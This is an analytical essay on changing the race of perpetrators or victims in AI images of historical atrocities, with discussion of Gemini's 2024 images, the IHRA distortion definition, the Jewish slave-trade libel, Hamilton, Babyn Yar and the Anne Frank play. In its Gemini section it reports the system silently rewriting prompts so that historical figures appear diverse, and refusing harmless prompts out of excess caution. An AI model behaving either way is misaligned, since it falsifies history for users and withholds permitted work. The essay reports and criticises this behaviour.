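# Changing the race of perpetrators or victims in AI depictions of historical atrocities

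## What it means to recast the perpetrators or victims of an atrocity

Some people ask AI image generators and chatbots for pictures or stories about a real atrocity with the race of the perpetrators or victims changed. For example, a user might ask for a picture of guards at a Nazi concentration camp as Black men, or of enslaved workers on a Mississippi cotton plantation as white people.

The request about the guards changes who committed the crime, because the picture would show Black people, whom the Nazis persecuted, as Nazi camp guards. The SS, the elite Nazi organisation that also led the murder of Europe's Jews, controlled the camps and selected its members by "racial" ancestry, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The SS*. Several thousand Black people were living in Germany when the Nazis took power. The regime viewed them as racially inferior and imprisoned, forcibly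 sterilised and murdered many of them, although it had no central programme for killing them, according to the museum's *The Nazi Persecution of Black People in Germany*.

The plantation request leaves the slaveholders as they were and changes the race of the people in the field. The depiction still shows forced labour and cruelty, but it no longer shows that the enslaved people were Africans and their descendants, or gives any sign of why they were the ones enslaved.

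Recasting means depicting participants in a real event as members of a racial or ethnic group other than their own. Perpetrator recasting does this to the people who committed an atrocity, and victim recasting does it to the people they committed it against. The usual worry about perpetrator recasting is blame shifting, which attaches responsibility to a group that did not commit the crime. A related worry is exoneration, which weakens the link between the crime and the group or ideology responsible. Exoneration can happen without blame shifting. For example, depicting an SS unit as racially mixed doesn't blame any particular group, but it weakens the connection between the camps and the belief in an Aryan master race. The worry about victim recasting is erasure, which hides the group that the perpetrators targeted and their reasons for targeting it.

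### The Gemini episode of February 2024

Both requests above are examples of requested recasting, in which the user asks for the change. A system can also make the change without being asked, as happened in the best-known case.

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to create images of people. Within three weeks, users of X were posting its pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. The New York Times traced one set to a man who had asked for a German soldier in 1943. Gemini refused, but when he tried again with the misspelled prompt "a 1943 German Solidier", it produced images of several people of colour in German uniform. His prompt did not mention race. Other users reported that Gemini would draw Chinese or Black couples on request but not white ones.

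It is hard to say how common all this was. AP could not verify which prompts produced the most widely shared images. Popular Science, in *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race*, reported that its staff could not replicate users' wider claims about the treatment of white people, and that experiences seemed to vary widely. The firmest evidence comes from reporters who ran prompts themselves. For The Verge's *Google apologizes for "missing the mark" after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (2024), one reporter got the same kind of German soldiers from the mobile app. Another asked for "a US senator from the 1800s" and received what appeared to be Black and Native American women, in a set that Gemini described as "diverse". The first woman senator, who was white, served in 1922. The Verge objected that images like those of the senators erase a real history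 of discrimination. This differs from the complaint about the soldiers and was an early sign that the episode involved two problems.

Google acknowledged "inaccuracies" on 21 February and paused Gemini's images of people the next day. On 23 February Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), which identified two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may well want a range, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless prompts.

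Raghavan did not describe the tuning. One common method was to add an instruction about diversity to the user's prompt before the image model received it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of such instructions on historical scenes in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They compiled 756 entries, each listing a group of people, a real event they were involved in, and their races or sexes as indicated by Wikipedia articles. They asked the image models DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion for the faces of these people, first plainly and then with a phrase such as "from diverse gender / racial groups", and used software to label each face. With the phrase added, DALL-E 3's accuracy score for the dominant race in a scene fell from about 77% to 72%, and Stable Diffusion's fell by two points or less.

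Those models are old now, but the study still shows that diversity instructions cannot have caused all the errors, because the plain prompts also scored below 80% on race. When Wan and colleagues looked up the historical facts and supplied them along with the diversity phrase, DALL-E 3's score recovered to between 78% and 81%. An instruction to vary people's race therefore need not falsify history if the system is also given the facts. Meta's image generator showed the same fault as Google's, producing Founding Fathers of colour that appear in *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs* (2024), a guide to spotting fakes.

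Gemini's images of German soldiers come up in almost every discussion of recasting, but they are a poor guide to cases where the user requests it. The man who wrote the prompt had not asked for the soldiers' race to be changed, and that was part of what angered people. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) had 29 people build collages with several image tools, one of which rewrote prompts in roughly the way Gemini did. Participants tended to reject such additions as unfactual and inauthentic. The researchers argue that a system can seem patronising when it changes what users meant without involving them. That objection doesn't apply when the user wants the change. The objection about history still does, because people who come across the picture later may not know what is false in it, even though the user does.

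Raghavan wrote that users who ask for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular historical context, "should absolutely get a response that accurately reflects what you ask for". That standard is clear enough for a white veterinarian or a German soldier of 1943. It doesn't resolve a request for Black guards at a concentration camp, where the type of person contradicts the historical context and a picture that matches the request would misrepresent the history.

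### Four cases

A request can change the people on either side of an atrocity, on both sides, or on neither.

| Case | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrators changed | Concentration camp guards drawn as Black men | Risk of blame shifting and of exoneration |
| Victims changed | Enslaved plantation workers drawn as white | Risk of erasure |
| Both changed | A plantation where Black owners hold white people in slavery | Role reversal if it is open fiction; all three risks if it passes for fact |
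| Neither changed | German soldiers of 1943 drawn as white men | No recasting, though the image can mislead in other ways |

Role-reversal fiction swaps the two groups, so that the historical victims hold power and the historical perpetrators suffer. It depends on an audience that knows the real history and notices the swap. Changing both sides may therefore be less misleading than changing one, since a complete inversion is easier to recognise as invention than a single altered face in an otherwise convincing scene.

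Shaw and colleagues use the Broadway musical *Hamilton* to argue that racially inaccurate casting is not always a problem. Audiences acclaimed the show, in which people of colour play the Founding Fathers, yet some of the Gemini images that caused outrage also showed non-white Founding Fathers. The example has limited relevance to atrocities, because *Hamilton* is not about one and theatregoers don't mistake its cast for a historical record.

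An AI image of an atrocity can also mislead when it changes the race of neither the perpetrators nor the victims. The Atlantic's *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis* opens by asking whether there is a right way for Google's AI to create fake images of Nazis, and remarks that the company apparently thought so. CBS News (2026), in *As world marks International Holocaust Remembrance Day*, reported a complaint from Jens-Christian Wagner, who directs the foundation that runs the Buchenwald memorial, that AI images of seemingly well-fed prisoners make the camps look tolerable.

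### When race is part of the crime

In the Holocaust and Atlantic slavery, the perpetrators used race to decide whom to harm, so a picture that changes the victims' race misrepresents why they were harmed as well as who they were. A picture that changes the race of earthquake victims is wrong only about who died, because race was not the reason they died.

Nazi Germany defined in law who counted as a Jew. The Nuremberg Laws, announced on 15 September 1935, reserved citizenship for people "of German or related blood" and banned marriage and sexual relations between them and Jews. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the laws classified anyone with three or four Jewish grandparents as a Jew and anyone with one or two as a *Mischling*, or "mixed-race person". People had to prove their descent with baptism records, Jewish community records, even gravestones. The government then extended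 the laws to Roma and Black people, and later anti-Jewish measures relied on the same definition of a Jew.

Race also governed who served as camp guards. Heinrich Himmler, who took over the SS in 1929, built it as a racial elite, and from 1931 an SS office vetted its members' marriages. During the war the SS used the same supposed racial expertise to rule on who counted as German. The museum notes that this ruling could mean life or death for a Polish forced labourer accused of sleeping with a German woman. A picture of Black SS guards therefore misrepresents the organisation as well as the guards' appearance, because an SS that admitted them could have existed only if it had been founded on a different idea.

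The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of the Trafficking of Enslaved Africans and Racialized Chattel Enslavement* (2026) makes the same point about slavery. Chattel enslavement treats people as property, and "racialized" means that race marked out who could be property. The Assembly adopted the resolution by 123 votes to 3, with 52 abstentions. It is a political document, and parts of it are disputed. Fortune (2026) reported that Cyprus's deputy ambassador, speaking for the European Union, objected to its legal claims, to what she called an unbalanced interpretation of history, and to superlatives that imply "a hierarchy among atrocity crimes". One can share her doubts about ranking atrocities and still accept that Atlantic slavery was racial.

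Race played different roles in slavery and the Holocaust, however. Arab News' *UN names African slave trade 'gravest crime against humanity'* includes the remark that slavery's proponents and beneficiaries "constructed a racist ideology" to justify it. On that account, the doctrine came after the profits, whereas the Nazis started from the doctrine. A depiction of Auschwitz without Jews therefore leaves no motive for the killing. A depiction of a plantation with white workers still leaves the profit from cotton as a motive, but it no longer shows the rule that determined who could be owned, or the beliefs that let slaveholders defend it.

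### The limits of the word "white"

Recasting can change the race of perpetrators or victims in any direction, though people tend to describe the problem as one of non-white perpetrators and white victims because of Gemini. The soldiers who massacred Chinese civilians and prisoners at Nanjing in 1937 and 1938 were Japanese, and the killers of the Tutsi in Rwanda in 1994 were Hutu extremists. Drawing either group as white Europeans would be perpetrator recasting, just as drawing Black camp guards is, but it would shift blame from non-white people to white people.

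Recasting can also happen between groups of the same race. New Lines Magazine recounts that in May 1992, non-Serbs in the Bosnian town of Prijedor had to wear white armbands or mark their houses with white flags. The armbands suggest that faces alone were not enough to tell people apart. Software that Wan and colleagues used sorts faces into seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. An automatic check based on these groups would miss a picture of Chinese soldiers killing Japanese civilians at Nanjing, because everyone in it is East Asian. It would also miss a picture that swapped Hutu and Tutsi.

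The word "race" is even harder to apply to the Holocaust. On 31 January 2022, the hosts of the American talk show *The View* were discussing a Tennessee school board's removal of *Maus*, Art Spiegelman's graphic book about the Holocaust, from its curriculum. One host, the actress Whoopi Goldberg, said that the Holocaust was not about race, since Jews and Nazis were "two white groups of people", but about "man's inhumanity to man", according to JTA's *Whoopi Goldberg says 'The Holocaust isn't about race'*. Her co-host Joy Behar objected that the Nazis had considered Jews a different race. Goldberg later apologised and said that, as a Black person, she had thought of racism as a matter of skin colour; her network suspended her for two weeks, according to DW's *Whoopi Goldberg suspended after Holocaust remarks* (2022).

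In an apparent reply, the US Holocaust Memorial Museum posted that "Jews were not defined by religion, but by race". The Nazis believed that Jews were a race, but they had no physical trait by which to identify them, so they relied on synagogue and church records. That is why, by the museum's own account, the Nuremberg Laws counted a grandparent as Jewish if he or she belonged to the Jewish religious community.

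Not all Jewish writers defended the word "race" either. An essay in the Jewish Journal called Jews a people and a religion, and pointed out that there are Black, Hispanic and Asian Jews. The Jewish Journal's *Dear Whoopi Goldberg* (2022) called race a red herring and said the offence was her refusal to give Jews any special identity. That seems the better explanation, and it applies well to images. Many of the Jews whom the Nazis murdered would be called white today, so a picture can give the victims plausible faces and still erase their identity as Jews. The phrase "man's inhumanity to man" is an example of universalising, which means presenting an atrocity as suffering common to humanity instead of a crime against a particular group.

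The museum commemorates Henny Schermann, a shop assistant from Frankfurt whom the Nazis gassed at Bernburg in 1942. An official wrote on the back of her prisoner photograph that she was a "stateless Jew" and a lesbian, and that she avoided the name "Sara", which a Nazi ordinance had added to the papers of every Jewish woman. A user could erase Jews from a picture of the camps without asking for lighter skin, by asking for prisoners with no star, no Jewish name and no caption identifying them.

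## How recasting perpetrators can shift blame

A picture of camp guards shows uniforms, a fence and some faces, but not how the SS chose its members. If the faces are Black, a viewer who doesn't know the history may well conclude that Black men ran the camp. The case against recasting perpetrators starts with this risk that viewers will blame the group they see.

The picture also hides the racial doctrine behind the camps, so the viewer has to find some other reason for the cruelty. They may conclude that these particular men were brutal or that war makes everyone brutal, and neither explanation involves Nazism.

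Some viewers already resent the group shown in the picture. Accusations about who was "really" behind a historical crime often spread as text, and a realistic image illustrates them. The person who made the image may not believe the accusation. A user might ask for a picture of Jewish slave traders out of curiosity and post it with an explanation, and someone else can then repost it without one.

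The main harm depends on the case. A picture of Black guards at Nazi camps looks wrong to anyone who knows roughly what the Nazis believed, and it doesn't support an existing accusation, because there is no popular theory that Black people ran the camps. Its main damage is probably that it hides Nazi ideology. A picture of Jewish slave traders is more dangerous as an accusation, because it looks plausible and would illustrate a decades-old claim.

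### Exoneration without a new culprit

The exoneration of the Wehrmacht, Germany's regular armed forces, was one of the most successful after the Second World War, and it accused no other nation or ethnic group. The Wehrmacht had worked closely with the SS, particularly on the Eastern Front, to round up and murder Jews, Roma and others. Vice's *Games Have Always Tried to Whitewash Nazis as Just 'German Soldiers'* describes how former Wehrmacht commanders cleared themselves in memoirs, promoting the myth that the army had fought brilliantly and taken no part in Nazi crimes. The myth also suited NATO's leaders, who wanted to rearm West Germany and learn from officers who had fought the Red Army. It spread to tabletop wargames, which often made the Germans the protagonists, and later to video games.

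Vice's essay mainly criticises the shooter *Battlefield V*. In one battle the player parachutes into Rotterdam with a German force, from a plane full of soldiers of several ethnicities who wear a random mix of national uniforms while a jumpmaster yells at them in German. Players are very unlikely to conclude that some non-German people attacked Rotterdam, but the scene gives no sign that these troops fought for a state with a racial doctrine. "Separating imagery and events from historical context is exactly how whitewashing happens," the essay argues. The mixed squads are only part of its larger complaint, which is about games that make German soldiers look heroic, whatever their colour.

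Still, a developer who checked recast images only for unfair accusations would let the Rotterdam scene through, because it singles nobody out.

### The IHRA definition of Holocaust distortion

The member countries of the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body, adopted the *Working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion* by consensus in Toronto on 10 October 2013. It defines denial as claiming that the Holocaust did not take place, and distortion as misrepresenting it, for example its causes, scale or perpetrators, without denying that it happened.

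The definition lists five forms of distortion, one of which is close to perpetrator recasting: attempts to blur responsibility for Nazi Germany's concentration and death camps "by putting blame on other nations or ethnic groups". The definition also covers exoneration even when no one else is blamed. It describes denial as an effort "to exonerate National Socialism and antisemitism from guilt", and it counts intentional efforts to excuse the Holocaust's "principal elements", including Germany's collaborators and allies, as distortion.

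A picture of Black camp guards seems to fit the IHRA definition's clause about blame almost word for word, but two limits make it unwise to rely on the clause too heavily. The IHRA calls the definition "legally non-binding", so it doesn't oblige an AI company to do anything. Its influence is political, as when the UN General Assembly used it in a January 2022 resolution condemning denial and distortion. The clause also covers only the camps, not the mass shootings of Jews outside them or other atrocities such as Nanjing and American slavery.

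The definition's drafters were concerned with people who make claims about the past and expect others to believe them, not with invented pictures. A later guide, IHRA's *Understanding Holocaust Distortion* (2021), explains that this form of distortion "shifts sole blame for the Holocaust onto local collaborators". Efraim Zuroff of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, which contributed to the definition, told The Jerusalem Post that distortion was a serious threat "especially in Eastern Europe". Someone who types a strange prompt into an image generator may not be claiming anything.

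The guide leaves some room for a wider reading. It says that distortion can result from ignorance as well as from a wish to deceive, and it adds a newer form, the use of Holocaust imagery for political, ideological or commercial purposes unrelated to the history. Applying the reasoning behind the definition to AI images is therefore reasonable, as long as one acknowledges that this extends the text.

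Many of the guards at the Treblinka death camp were auxiliaries from Ukraine and other parts of the Soviet Union, so a picture that shows them as guards is accurate and isn't recasting. An image generator that showed only Germans as perpetrators would also distort history, because the IHRA counts ignoring the role of local collaborators as distortion. A picture shifts blame when it shows collaborators in place of the Germans who built and ran the system.

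### The claim that Jews dominated the slave trade

The most useful example of shifting blame for slavery relied almost entirely on words rather than images. In 1991 the Nation of Islam, a Black nationalist religious movement led by Louis Farrakhan, published *The Secret Relationship Between Blacks and Jews*. According to JTA's *Historians Contest Farrakhan Claim That Jews Predominated in Slave Trade*, the book alleges that Jews had a more disproportionate share in the slave trade than any other ethnic group in the Americas. Critics, including prominent Black leaders, replied that the book distorted history to suit the movement's politics.

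Two leading historians of slavery, David Brion Davis of Yale and Seymour Drescher of the University of Pittsburgh, raised the matter with their profession. On 5 January 1995 the Council of the American Historical Association (1995) passed a resolution that "condemns as false any statement alleging that Jews played a disproportionate role" in slave labour or the Atlantic slave trade. The resolution also deplored any misuse of history to demonise a racial, ethnic, religious or cultural group. *Revision for Revisionist History*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, welcomed the resolution and said the association had avoided controversy for 111 years.

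Davis and Drescher argued mostly that Jews had limited opportunity to take part in the slave trade and slavery. Spain and Portugal barred Jews from their empires. By the sixteenth century, most Western European Jews who had survived persecution without converting had fled east. Jews could take a larger part as merchants and planters in Holland and its colonies, but they were always a minority there. In the American South, they were never more than a tiny fraction of the white population or of the slaveholders. The American Center for Democracy, an advocacy group, quotes Drescher's estimate that Jewish merchants probably bought or sold no more than a fraction of 1% of the twelve million Africans whom the trade carried off.

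The accusation is therefore a wild exaggeration, though some Jews did trade and own slaves, as did people from many other groups. Davis and Drescher's list of participants includes Arabs, Berbers, Danes and Native Americans, as well as thousands of people of African descent in the Americas who became slaveholding farmers or planters.

Pictures are harder to judge than sentences because they don't state proportions that a historian can check. A picture of a single Jewish merchant at a slave auction may even be true of somebody. The same goes for a picture of a Black slaveholder, which isn't recasting if such a person could have appeared in the scene. The picture becomes false when it is used to represent the whole trade, or when a user asks for ten slave traders, all of them Jewish. An AI system that looks at one image at a time could miss this.

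AJC, the American Jewish Committee, reproduces a tweet with an image card falsely claiming that 78% of American slave owners "were ethnic jews". The person who posted it defended the card by saying that it listed its sources. An AI-made picture that recast slave owners as Jews would make the same accusation without citing a figure or source that anyone could check. Mark Caplan, a research analyst at the Anti-Defamation League, told JTA in the 1990s that people whom Farrakhan reached before legitimate sources did would be "captive to his version of events". A realistic image could similarly mislead people who know little about the slave trade.

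If people believe the accusation, the European states and planters who ran the trade also look less responsible.

### What experiments with crime news suggest

Research on television crime news offers some evidence that a suspect's race can change what viewers think of a whole group. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Prime Suspects*, Gilliam and Iyengar (2000) showed Los Angeles residents a local newscast that included a crime report. Depending on the version, the report showed a Black suspect, a white suspect or no suspect. The researchers created both suspects from the same man by altering his skin colour on a computer, so they recast the perpetrator without changing anything else about the crime.

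Seeing the Black suspect increased white viewers' support for punitive approaches to crime and made their attitudes towards Black people more negative. It did not have these effects on Black viewers. Many people who had seen the version without a suspect later remembered seeing one, and most of them remembered a Black man. Gilliam and Iyengar argue that local news had taught viewers a "script" in which crime is violent and the criminals are non-white men, and that viewers used this script as a shortcut for thinking about crime and race.

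These experiments are designed to resemble ordinary viewing. Nieman Reports' *Children and Violence* describes a related experiment on youth crime, in which shoppers at a Los Angeles mall watched a fifteen-minute newscast with commercials. They were told it had been chosen at random from that week's programmes. The crime report followed the first commercial break, and the young murder suspect was Black or Hispanic in one version and white or Asian in another.

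Later work supports the idea that people fill in missing information with what they expect. In experiments reported by the University of Illinois, participants saw news stories about a number of suspects without being told their race. Heavy news viewers were more likely to apply their stereotype of Black people, apparently without seeing any Black suspect, and this increased their support for the death penalty. The effects also depend on the viewer. North Carolina State University's *Depictions of Race on TV News Can Influence Perception of Police* (2015) describes an experiment using edited newscasts with seven stories about criminal suspects. Depictions of race strongly influenced non-white viewers' support for the police.

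This suggests that a recast image may do harm even if nobody comes to believe something false about the past. Gilliam and Iyengar's viewers judged a whole group more harshly after seeing one suspect in one news report. A picture of a Black guard whipping prisoners might have the same effect. It matches the script of the violent Black man, even though nobody accuses Black people of running the camps, so it could harden a viewer's attitude to Black people without changing their beliefs about Nazi Germany.

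That is a guess, and crime news is only a partial analogy. Viewers take a local newscast as a report of recent events near where they live, and the researchers asked them about crime and punishment today. Somebody looking at a picture of 1943 has less reason to connect it with their neighbours. Local news had also repeated its script for years, whereas a Black SS guard is an unfamiliar image. The analogy works best where an image repeats a familiar accusation, as with the Jewish slave trader, but even there the effect may differ in size. Experiments on altered photographs and films are more relevant to historical belief.

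### Hamilton and the missing Black characters

The longest public argument about recasting people who took part in an atrocity is about *Hamilton*. Several of the founders in the musical, including George Washington and Thomas Jefferson, owned slaves, although the musical isn't about slavery.

Lin-Manuel Miranda, who wrote *Hamilton* and played the lead, presented it as a story of early America with a cast that looks like the country today. The casting was meant to give people of colour a claim on a founding that had excluded them. Leslie Odom Jr., who played Aaron Burr, said being in the show let him reclaim a part of history that had not felt open to him.

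The historian Lyra Monteiro made the best-known case against the casting of *Hamilton* in the journal *The Public Historian*, and restated it in Slate's *A Hamilton Skeptic on Why the Show Isn't As Revolutionary* (2016). She loved the show as theatre but called it "highly problematic" as a source of information about the past. She pointed out that people of colour fill the main roles, but no historical people of colour appear in the story. The show treats Jefferson as the one bad founder who kept slaves and never mentions that Washington did. The Schuylers, the rich family that Hamilton married into, were "huge slave owners", and Hamilton himself used slaves whom he hired from their owners. Monteiro argues that the show is "still white history" and that the casting helps to disguise this.

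Annette Gordon-Reed, a Harvard historian known for her books on Jefferson and the enslaved Hemings family, replied in the National Council on Public History's *Hamilton* (2016). She listened to the cast album every day but agreed with most of Monteiro's criticism. Her essay is more useful here than Monteiro's because she explains how the casting produces its effect.

Gordon-Reed argues that although an actor's job is to pretend to be someone else, the audience of *Hamilton* must notice that the actors are Black, or it will miss the point that the founding belongs to Black people too. But it must not notice this so strongly that it feels uncomfortable when Black performers sing about how lucky they are to be alive in an age of slavery. She asks readers to imagine the show with white actors and consider whether its rosy view of the founders would grate, and whether people would notice that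 it has no Black characters apart from a brief reference to Sally Hemings, whom Jefferson enslaved. She thinks the casting protects the show from both complaints. Viewers don't notice the missing Black characters "because the stage is full of black people".

If she is right, *Hamilton* recasts slaveholders without shifting any blame, but it mildly exonerates the founders, whose slaveholding fades from view, and erases the people they enslaved. No critic in this exchange suggests that audiences conclude that Black people owned Washington's plantation. Erasure is usually a worry about changing the victims' race, but here it results from changing the perpetrators' race. When a Black actor plays the master, the audience can't tell masters from slaves by skin colour, so the show has to identify enslaved people in some other way or leave them out.

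A reader called Divya noticed this difficulty in a comment under Gordon-Reed's essay, although she was defending the show. She considered whether Miranda could have put enslaved people or Black soldiers in the background, and wrote that with a multiracial cast, the audience would struggle to tell the Black soldiers from the white ones. An AI picture of a plantation with a Black overseer and Black field hands would have the same problem. It might be accurate, since some overseers were Black, but if the user had asked for a Black man in place of a white one, the picture would no longer show a racial line between the overseer and the field hands.

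Divya also defended the show better than some of its professional admirers. Monteiro and Gordon-Reed objected that the "then and now" slogan implies that early America was white. Divya answered that it refers to who held power, not who lived there. She added that a two-hour biography of a man whose main conflicts were with other white politicians was bound to sideline Black Americans, whoever played the leads. As an immigrant from India who had grown up in Charlottesville, Jefferson's home town, she saw no contradiction in feeling connected to the founding while condemning the founders' slaveholding.

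Her point about biography offers another explanation for the missing characters. Many books and films about the founders have left Black people out without recasting anyone. Monteiro herself suspected that Miranda was following his main source, Ron Chernow's biography of Hamilton. The casting may therefore have hidden an omission that would have happened anyway. Staging Gordon-Reed's all-white *Hamilton* would test how much the casting affects an audience, but she offered it as a thought experiment. The two historians' case rests on their reading of the show and its reception.

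The novelist Ishmael Reed thought that casting Black actors as the founders mocked the people the founders had enslaved. Gordon-Reed found this argument weaker than Monteiro's, and read Monteiro as saying that a Black cast was not wrong in itself. The historian Nancy Isenberg warned audiences not to rely on the musical for accurate history. In *It's not "just a musical"* (2016), Monteiro noted that her review had drawn varied reactions, including four responses on the council's blog.

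### Do viewers take casting literally?

One could object that people don't learn history from an actor's face. Theatregoers who watch a Black man play Jefferson know that Jefferson was white, and they might be just as able to make that distinction when they look at a picture.

The shooter *Call of Duty: WWII* (2017) provoked a dispute about this kind of recasting. Its online mode lets players appear as Black or white, male or female, on either side, including the German. Charlie Hall of the gaming site Polygon drew attention to the feature after he met a Black woman in the German ranks. Michael Condrey, co-founder of the studio that made the game, accepted that no Black soldiers would have served there, but he wanted players to have a soldier who looked like them, according to PC Gamer's *Call of Duty*. "We're not making a statement about the authenticity of the Axis force," he said. The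 studio also left swastikas out of the online mode.

Mic's *'Call of Duty: WW2'* argued that both sides had a point. If players want to see people like themselves in games, people of every background should be able to play the villain as well as the hero, but putting characters of color among the Nazis could obscure what the regime did and to whom. A critic at Digitally Downloaded was much harsher, arguing that the only way to honour those who fought in a war is to remember it as it happened, and that Condrey had turned a war that killed 60 million people into a place to hang out with friends.

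Condrey's defence seems right about blame shifting. Players know that a soldier's face represents the person playing. Black soldiers also appear on both sides, so players can't infer from a soldier's race which side was guilty. The defence is weaker against the charge that the game exonerates the Germans. The game removes the swastikas and gives both armies the same range of faces, so the German team is just the other team. Condrey said elsewhere that players would fight as Germans and never as Nazis, which is close to the distinction the Wehrmacht's generals promoted after the war. None of these articles offers evidence about what players came to believe, so they don't show how often this happens.

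The defence also depends on conditions that many AI images don't meet. A theatre audience can tell an actor from the character, and a player knows that another person chose the avatar on screen. A photorealistic image of a Black SS guard has no actor behind the character, so the face is part of what the picture seems to record. If the user changed only the guards, every guilty person in the picture is Black and nobody else is. *Call of Duty* avoids this pattern by mixing races on both sides.

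Knowledge of the period protects some viewers from being misled, but more in some cases than in others. Most adults who have heard of Hitler will find a Black SS man odd and may suspect a fake. Far fewer know what share of slave traders were Jewish, or which units carried out a massacre in a war they have barely heard of. The objection that viewers will notice the error is therefore strongest for the Gemini soldiers, which became famous because they looked absurd, and much weaker for recast images that look ordinary.

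## How recasting victims can erase whose suffering it was

A picture of slavery that shows white workers picking cotton under an overseer leaves out the enslaved Black people who did this work, even though it doesn't falsely accuse anyone. It also hides the racial rule that let slaveholders own them and their children.

The rest of the argument is less certain, because it depends on how people use the picture. A group that asks for a memorial, an apology or compensation has to show that somebody wronged it as a group. If the public remembers only that plantation work was brutal, the request starts to look like a demand for special treatment. Another group can also claim that its own ancestors suffered the same thing, either to ask for recognition itself or to argue that they never complained.

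Many depictions erase victims by omission, leaving their identity vague without putting anyone else in their place. They can do this using only true statements. Presenting someone else as the victims usually requires a falsehood that a historian can refute. Both practices are much older than image generators.

### The monument at Babyn Yar

On 29 and 30 September 1941, German forces and their auxiliaries shot more than 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar (Babi Yar in Russian), a ravine in Kyiv. The killing continued under the occupation, and Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, estimates that 70,000 to 100,000 people died there in all. Most were Jews, but the Germans also murdered Roma, Soviet prisoners of war, disabled people, communists, partisans and Ukrainian nationalists at the site.

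The Soviet authorities were slow to mark the site. According to an account published by the Mémorial de la Shoah (2016), the Holocaust museum in Paris, tonnes of earth covered the ravine in 1962, and a busy road was built afterwards. A broadcasting tower went up in 1973 on the site of the Jewish cemetery, which the Nazis had begun to destroy.

In September 1966, people held unofficial rallies at the ravine that surprised the authorities. Three weeks later a stone appeared, according to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, a Ukrainian organisation. Its inscription said a monument would be built to "the Soviet people—victims of the fascists' crimes" during the occupation.

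The monument took another ten years. A student research poster by Sacilotto dates the unveiling to 2 July 1976 and notes that it received little publicity. The Conversation gives the official name as "The Monument to Soviet citizens and POWs shot by the Nazi Occupiers" and explains that the massacre of Jews did not fit the official Soviet version of the war. According to the monument's inscription, in Russian and Ukrainian, the German fascist invaders had murdered a hundred thousand inhabitants of Kiev there between 1941 and 1943.

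Apart from the round number, it is hard to find anything false in that sentence. The dead were Soviet citizens, and most of them lived in Kyiv. But the Germans shot the victims of those two days in September because they were Jews. They had ordered the city's Jews to assemble, and the Jews' neighbours stayed at home. The inscription left out that the victims were Jews and described them in a way that suited the Soviet state.

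A monument that named only Jews would have left out the many dead who were not Jewish. One can defend the wording on that ground, but it is a good reason to name several groups, as Yad Vashem does in a single sentence, rather than none.

In 1989 the inscription was translated into Yiddish, the language many of the victims had spoken, but it still described the people the Germans murdered as inhabitants of Kiev, without identifying them as Jews. A separate Jewish memorial followed in 1991.

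An AI picture of the shootings that recasts the victims as Russians might look identical to an accurate one, and only the prompt and the caption would reveal the change.

### How Anne Frank's words changed on the way to Broadway

Anne Frank hid from the Nazis in Amsterdam for two years with her family and four other Jews, and died in the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp in 1945. The Hollywood screenwriters Frances Goodrich and Albert Hackett adapted her diary into a play, which opened on Broadway on 5 October 1955. It won the Pulitzer Prize and was performed in many countries, according to the Anne Frank House's *Otto Frank and the play 'The Diary of Anne Frank'*.

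The diary expresses conflicting views of being Jewish, some of which Ian Buruma collected in a 1998 review of two books about the play for The New York Review of Books. Anne wrote that Jews could never become just Dutch or just English, but also that her first wish after the war was to become Dutch. She wanted people to overlook "Jew or non-Jew" and see the young girl in her. She was more definite about suffering, writing that Jews had had to suffer through all the ages and that it had made them strong.

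That thought stayed in the play until quite late in the drafting, according to Graver's *An Obsession with Anne Frank* (1997). In the sixth version, Peter, the boy in hiding with Anne, bursts out that they are trapped like rabbits "Because we're Jews!" Anne answers, "We're not the only Jews that've had to suffer," and speaks of Jews suffering through the ages.

The director, Garson Kanin, called this "an embarrassing piece of special pleading". He wrote to the playwrights in November 1954 that people had suffered throughout history for being English, French, German, Ethiopian, "Negro" and so on. In his view, it was "incidental" that the people suffering in this play were Jews, and the play could "spread its theme into the infinite" if Anne said instead that minorities had always been oppressed.

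In the Broadway production, Anne says, "We're not the only people that've had to suffer," and adds that there have always been people who had to, "sometimes one race … sometimes another." The speech isn't in the diary, as The Forward's *The Anne Frank play that was too dark, honest and Jewish* points out. Changing "Jews" to "people" moves the family in the attic from Jewish history into a general history of misfortune. Kanin also had Peter's outburst cut and replaced the solemn Hanukkah hymn "Maoz Tzur" with a more cheerful song.

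All the peoples on Kanin's list have suffered, but the list leaves out that the eight people hiding above an office in Amsterdam were there because they were Jews. Buruma, who defends the play in other respects, thought Kanin had missed the point badly and might never have understood it.

The novelist Meyer Levin, whose own stage version the producers had rejected, spent decades blaming the change on the playwright Lillian Hellman, whom he accused of a Stalinist and anti-Zionist plot. Graver found from unpublished letters that Kanin played a far larger part in it. But Anne's father, Otto Frank, had wanted something similar, and as the only one of the eight to survive, he could hardly be called an outsider appropriating Jewish suffering. He told the playwrights that the play should not focus on a distinctively Jewish situation, and he hoped it would show people where discrimination and hatred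 lead. He later told an Israeli journalist that antisemitism was the main example of a wider prejudice, and that one had to fight the root.

Still, the play seems to have misled some people. In American Theatre's *The Diversity of Anne Frank* (2018), Randi Boyette, who teaches about the Holocaust for the Anti-Defamation League, said she had seen students read the 1955 version without realising that the Franks were Jewish. This is one teacher's experience, but it is remarkable for a play with a Hanukkah scene. The change she described was in the script and did not involve anyone's skin colour.

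### Ozick's objection

The American novelist and essayist Cynthia Ozick fiercely attacked what had become of the diary in "Who Owns Anne Frank?", which The New Yorker published in October 1997 as the play was returning to Broadway. She accused almost everyone who had handled the diary, including Otto Frank, the translators and the playwrights, of sentimentalising, Americanising or falsifying it. When she read from the essay at Harvard, The Harvard Crimson (2000) quoted her description of the diary as "an instrument of surrogate truth, the pure made impure". She also wondered whether it might have been better if the diary had been lost.

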